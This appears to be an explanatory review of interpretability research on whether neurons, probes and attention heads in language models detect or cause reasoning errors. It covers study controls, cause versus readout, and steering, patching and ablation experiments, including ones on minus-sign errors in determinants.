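Random mistakes in the labels mostly make a detector look worse than it is, but systematic ones can make it look better. For example, if the labelling model treats "wait" as a sign of an error, a neuron that responds to "wait" will seem to detect errors.

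*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used Claude Haiku to label 21,238 continuations and checked its labels against those of Claude Sonnet. The comparison can find careless mistakes, but two models from the same company may share biases. Human checks on a random sample would be more independent, and a calculator can check arithmetic exactly.

Results can also vary with model size. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested nine models and found an AUROC above 0.9 in five of them, including 0.977 for one with 72 billion parameters. But the AUROC was only 0.669 for one with 7 billion and 0.762 for one with 14 billion. Most studies of individual neurons use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and this uneven pattern suggests their results may not hold even for slightly larger models.

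### Controls for a convincing study

Suppose researchers want to show that certain neurons are linked to multiplication errors such as 17 × 4 = 58. A convincing study would do the following:

1. Sample many attempts at each question, compare attempts only within questions, and keep all attempts at a question in either the training set or the test set.
2. Check every multiplication with a calculator and mark the first wrong one in each trace.
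3. Measure activations at the equals sign, before the model writes the result, and compare traces of similar length at similar positions.
4. Choose the neurons on one set of questions and test them on another, alongside matched random neurons and neurons chosen with shuffled labels.
5. Report how much the neurons add to a detector that already uses the question, length, position, wording and token probabilities.
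6. Report the share of alarms that are right when errors are as common as in normal use.
7. Insert words that activate the neurons into correct traces, and reword incorrect traces without changing the mistake.
8. Repeat the search with resampled questions and different phrasing, report how much the lists of neurons overlap, and test the method on models of several sizes.

Some of these controls don't require generating new traces. Bulut, for example, tested the effect of difficulty on traces that other researchers had already published.

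## Does finding neurons that track an error mean finding its cause?

Even a neuron that passes all of these controls may play no part in producing the error. It may instead respond to something else in the model that helps produce it. In the diagram below, arrows point from causes to effects.

```
Cause:     earlier state → neuron → wrong number
Readout:   neuron ← earlier state → wrong number
```

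Suppose the earlier state is a misreading of the question that occurs in half of all attempts, and the neuron is active exactly when it occurs. The model answers wrongly in 80% of attempts with the misreading and 20% of those without it. The neuron then predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.80, whether it is a cause or a readout. Setting it to zero would distinguish the two cases. The error rate would fall from 50% to 20% if the neuron is a cause, because the misreading could no longer affect the number, but would stay at 50% if it is a readout.

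### A signal in the first step

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from May 2026, tested both prediction and intervention, using full residual stream vectors instead of single neurons. In Qwen2.5-3B, one of the nine models it covered, a probe on the first reasoning step predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words of that step reached 0.59. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

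The researchers conclude that models internally detect their own errors even when the text doesn't reveal them, but their comparison favours the probe. The probe reads an internal vector that contains information about the question, whereas the text classifier received only the first step and classified it by word frequencies. Much of the probe's advantage could therefore come from recognising hard questions, as Bulut's results suggest. The 0.79 also comes from only 89 traces, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84.

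The researchers then tried to improve accuracy in four ways.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from the probe's error direction (best strength) | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Using the probe, not chance, to pick one of 12 attempts | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Asking the model to try again | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Blending in vectors from a correct trace, half and half | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

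The second and third methods don't test causation, because they don't change the model's activations. Picking an attempt tests how well the probe ranks attempts at the same problem. It did poorly compared with a majority vote among the 12 attempts, which reached 75% in both models. Asking for a second try tests whether the model can revise its work. Accuracy rose by just one point even when the researchers asked only after answers they knew to be wrong, so a perfect error detector would have helped no more than that.

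### Does patching test the cause or break the text?

The fall to 0% is the study's most dramatic result and also the hardest to interpret. The patch replaced each vector in the new attempt with a mixture:

new vector = (1 − α) × original vector + α × vector from a correct trace

The 3-billion-parameter model solved no problems when its vectors were mixed equally with those from the correct trace (α = 0.5), but replacing them completely left its accuracy at 35%. A made-up example shows how this can happen. If a model's vectors are always close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), swapping one for the other gives a vector that the later layers can process. The halfway point, (0, 0), never occurs in normal use, so the later layers may not be able to process it.

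*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often produce unnatural internal states. In the neuron study, the two traces also contain different words, so a vector from the middle of one calculation may land in the middle of another. The study reports that patching destroyed the coherence of the output. The 0% accuracy therefore mainly measures the damage done by the patch. Patching in vectors from a second incorrect trace would have tested this, because if accuracy fell just as far, the fall would have nothing to do with correctness.

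A gentler test subtracted only the error direction. Accuracy stayed at 65% in the smaller model and rose from 33% to 47% in the larger one. These percentages fit samples of 23 and 15 problems, so the larger model probably went from five correct answers to seven. The study shows that these interventions repair reasoning poorly, but its conclusion that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" goes further than the evidence.

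### Why a good predictor can be a poor control

Steering along a probe's direction can fail for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of an error signal and a topic signal, and neuron B's activation is the topic signal alone. Subtracting B from A leaves the error signal, so the best probe gives B a large negative weight. Steering along the probe's direction then changes B, which is unrelated to errors.

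*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general form. If Δμ is the difference between the average activations in two groups, and Σ describes how the neurons vary together within each group, then

- the groups differ along Δμ
- the best linear probe (under standard assumptions) uses Σ⁻¹Δμ

These directions usually differ when neurons vary together, as A and B do.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating sparse autoencoder features that mattered for both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only for the probe and 1% for random features.

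Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers partly fixes this problem. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), this improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Failure to steer a model with an ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

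Correctness may be harder to control than other properties. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle of combining six numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while 10 × 50 − 75 solves the puzzle. The puzzle is useful because every intermediate state can be labelled exactly by whether the model can still reach the target from there without backtracking.

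Probes predicted whether the final answer was correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace. The researchers then steered the model with probe directions, mean differences and vectors trained to make correct answers more likely. Steering attention heads corrected at most 5 of 256 test answers, and the same settings made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong. The vectors changed features of the traces, such as their length and the amount of backtracking, but didn't reliably improve the answers.

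One explanation is that fixing an error takes more information than a correctness signal contains. In the pencil problem, a signal that 58 is wrong doesn't provide the 68 that should replace it. In the number puzzle, a push towards "correct" doesn't specify which two numbers to combine. The same steering vector would have to produce a different correction for every problem.

The gap between prediction and control also appears outside mathematics, on a task where every error needs the same correction. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of medical cases, and the model missed 79 of 144 hazards. A probe on its internal vectors separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Their most successful steering method corrected 19 of the 79 misses and undid 4 of the 65 correct detections.

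Apparent successes also need checking. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* steered Gemma 2 9B along a direction that predicted whether the model would carry an inserted error forward. Error rates for three types of example stayed near 0%, 0% and 94% at every steering strength. When the researchers pooled the three types, the error rate seemed to rise from 5% to 30%, but this came from the mix of examples, as the three rates average about 31%.

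### Where models write a wrong minus sign

A wrong sign in a calculation occupies a single token, so it is a much smaller target than a wrong line of reasoning. In November 2026, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar studied such errors in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a four-by-four matrix, a sum of terms with alternating signs. It wrote a minus where the third term needed a plus, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and answered 323 instead of 83.

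The researchers collected 1,528 solutions with sign errors and 1,725 correct ones from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Half of the tests used determinants and half used integration by parts, a calculus method that also requires careful tracking of minus signs. They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favoured the sign the model wrote.

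This lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of the clear error cases, depending on the model and task. MLP blocks in a few late layers contributed most to it. But correct signs mostly followed the same pattern, often through the same layers. The study therefore found where models write signs, but not what makes a sign wrong. It also examined whole layers instead of individual neurons.

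The main intervention used a "sign direction", d, calculated from the difference between the model's output weights for the minus and plus tokens and scaled to length 1. At selected late layers, it changed the output of the MLP block:

new output = output − α × (output · d) × d

Setting α = 1 removes the output's component along d, while setting α = 3 reverses the component and doubles its size. The table gives the results for α = 3. A flip means that the model came to favour a plus.

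| Model | Minus flipped in faulty determinants | Minus flipped in correct determinants | Minus flipped in faulty integrals | Minus flipped in correct integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28% | 42% | 37% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

Random directions of the same size flipped only one of 923 faulty cases, so the effect is specific to the sign direction. However, in five of the ten tests, including four of the five on determinants, the intervention flipped correct minus signs more often than wrong ones. It gives some control over whether the model writes a minus sign, but it does not reliably distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones, which a correction would require.

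Patching supported the same conclusion. Inserting the average activation from correct solutions into faulty ones repaired almost none of them. As with the averaged steering vectors for reworded problems, averaging may have removed the information needed to solve each problem.

Phi-4 is the study's main evidence that researchers can locate an error without being able to control it. The lead peaked late in 97% of its clear determinant errors, the highest share of any model, yet steering hardly worked. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this result before running the held-out test. Their reasons are that Phi-4 favoured the wrong sign by a median of 17.8 logits in determinants, so even a large push rarely changed the outcome, and that about 15 late layers contributed to the sign.

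The second reason also makes Phi-4 a less striking counterexample. The study counts an error as localised if the lead peaks in the last quarter of the layers, however many components produce it. If localisation instead means that only a few components are responsible, Phi-4's errors are among the least localised in the study, and the model's resistance to steering is unsurprising.

### A constant push can contribute to an error

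The results for Qwen show a weakness in comparing correct and faulty runs. Two of its late MLP layers push towards a minus whichever sign the model writes. A layer between them pushes the other way, most strongly when the model writes a plus. The made-up numbers below show how this could produce an error.

| | Correct run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push towards minus | 3 | 3 |
| Opposing push towards plus | 5 | 1 |
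| Lead of minus over plus | −2 | +2 |

The constant push has a paired difference of 0, so the measures of context dependence would discard it. But ablation could find it, because removing it from the faulty run would change the lead from +2 to −1 and correct the sign. The opposing push also contributes to the error. It has a paired difference of 4, so the measures would find it, and it explains why one run fails and the other doesn't.

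### Neurons that everything depends on

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can pick out components that the model needs for every answer. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would disable a model. They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top ones to zero one after another.

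Removing three neurons was enough to break some models. In Gemma 7B, it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. Three of the larger models, with around 70 billion parameters, failed completely on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming after losing their critical neurons. Qin and colleagues use "neuron" to cover more than the hidden units of an MLP block. Most of the critical neurons are in the step that writes the block's result back to the residual stream.

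The method found the same neurons in a given model for any input of more than ten tokens, so their importance doesn't depend on whether the text contains a mistake. Setting them to zero would stop the model from writing 17 × 4 = 58, but also from writing the correct answer, 68. To show that a component causes an error, an ablation must make the right answer more likely and leave other correct answers intact.

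### Effects that don't add up

A neuron's effect can also depend on the strength of an intervention or on other neurons. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, using coordinates of attention heads' outputs, which they call neurons. They looked for neurons that could make Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French without any examples in the prompt.

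The researchers first ranked the neurons by difference times gradient, then tested a sample of the 16 with the highest predicted benefit. Changing some of these neurons made the correct translation less likely. For others, the effect didn't grow in proportion to the change in activation. When they changed two neurons together, the best strength could differ between the two.

A list of neurons ranked one at a time can therefore include some that make matters worse. It can also miss neurons that duplicate each other's effect. In the sign study, removing the contribution of a single MLP layer usually had little effect. On determinants, removing the contributions of five layers together reduced the wrong sign's lead by an average of 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen. Testing each layer separately would have wrongly suggested that most of them didn't matter.

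Ernst and colleagues accounted for these interactions by repeatedly re-estimating the effects and adjusting the whole set of neurons together. Changing 1 to 64 neurons was then usually enough to make the model perform a task, often about as well as when it was given ten examples. The tasks were short, such as translating a word or naming a capital, and the models could already do them. Still, the results show that changing a small set of neurons can control a model well when the method accounts for how they interact.

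### Errors that begin in attention

An error may come from a part of the model other than its MLP neurons. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (January 2026) traced errors in longer reasoning chains to particular attention heads. They tested four models on seven tasks, such as multiplying long numbers and counting objects, to which they could add steps without requiring any new skill.

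In each task, most errors came from one or two kinds of mistake. In a parity task with 50 actions, for example, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. This gave the researchers specific tokens to examine. They collected correct and incorrect predictions at these tokens, set one attention head to zero at a time, and measured how the probabilities changed.

Removing any of about ten heads in Qwen2.5-7B destroyed correct and incorrect predictions alike, as removing the critical neurons did. Almost none of the other heads supported both kinds of prediction. Removing any one of four heads that supported incorrect predictions raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. On newly sampled cases, removing such heads corrected many errors and preserved most correct predictions, so these ablations meet the standard that removing the critical neurons does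 not.

Three of those four heads are in the model's first layer. Their activity would affect MLP neurons in later layers, so those neurons could differ between correct and faulty runs without being the source of the error. This result is compatible with the sign study, which found no single attention head that carried the wrong sign. The sign study intervened only at the token before the sign and scored individual heads only in the last 13 layers, while Li, Li and colleagues tested heads throughout the model and removed them at every token.

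They turned the finding into a method for correcting errors during generation. When the model is unusually uncertain about its next token, a small classifier selects three heads from a list of eight, and the method removes each one separately and takes a majority vote. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over the seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%. Choosing heads at random and forbidding the model's first choice of token and sampling another were both less effective.

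Accuracy reached 61.3% when the method was given the exact location of each error. This is an upper limit, because the method would not normally have those locations. With the same correction method, the uncertainty signal captured only about a third of the possible gain, which shows how much depends on finding the faulty step. The benefit was smaller in the newer Qwen3-8B, whose average rose from 80.5% to 82.1% with the uncertainty signal and to 86.1% with exact locations.

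### Why some repairs work

Other interventions have corrected errors, including AdaRAS steering, transferring arithmetic activations between formats, and copying attention activity for 9.8 and 9.11. The most successful, judging by reported results, is in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* by Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026). They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer school word problems directly, and it got only 8.7% right. They then took the residual stream vector at one token of a written solution to the same problem and copied it to the end of the direct-answer prompt.

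At least one such patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the written solution was wrong. This result seems to contradict the failures above, since vectors from incorrect traces could produce correct answers.

Much of the contrast comes from how the two studies count success. A 100-token solution provides about 1,600 patches, because the researchers tried 16 layers at each token. They counted a problem as recovered if any patch worked, and identifying that patch requires knowing the answer. With the same relative position and layer for every problem, the best patch recovered at most about 80%, compared with 84.6% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

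The patch may also work by starting a fresh attempt, which can succeed where the first one failed, rather than by repairing a mistake. This seems to happen with vectors from early in a solution, which often made the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction to answer directly. Those replies were much more likely to be right. Only 20.7% of the successful patches still worked when random vectors of the same length replaced the originals. The original vectors therefore contained useful information, but it could have been about the problem or the instruction to reason rather than the error.

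The experiments also differ in where the inserted activity came from. The arithmetic transfer and this study both used activity from a run on the same problem, which can contain the problem's numbers, a plan or even the answer. Most of the failed steering experiments used an average over many problems. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), built a separate direction for each question by comparing vectors that had led to the right answer with vectors that had not, and found a working direction for most questions. This supports the idea that problem-specific information matters, but the method again requires knowing which patches succeeded.

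Even a successful patch doesn't prove that the model normally produces the behaviour in the same way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that patches can act through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, although researchers disagree about how common this is. Removing an attention head avoids part of this problem because it adds no activity from another run, but it can still put the model in an unnatural state.

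Finally, longer tasks make it harder for an intervention to succeed. The arithmetic and sign studies measured an intervention's effect on one token or a short answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* required the model to continue to a correct final answer, so a patch could fix one step and still fail because of an error in a later one. If a solution had five vulnerable steps and an intervention made each one right 90% of the time, independently, 59% of the solutions would be correct.
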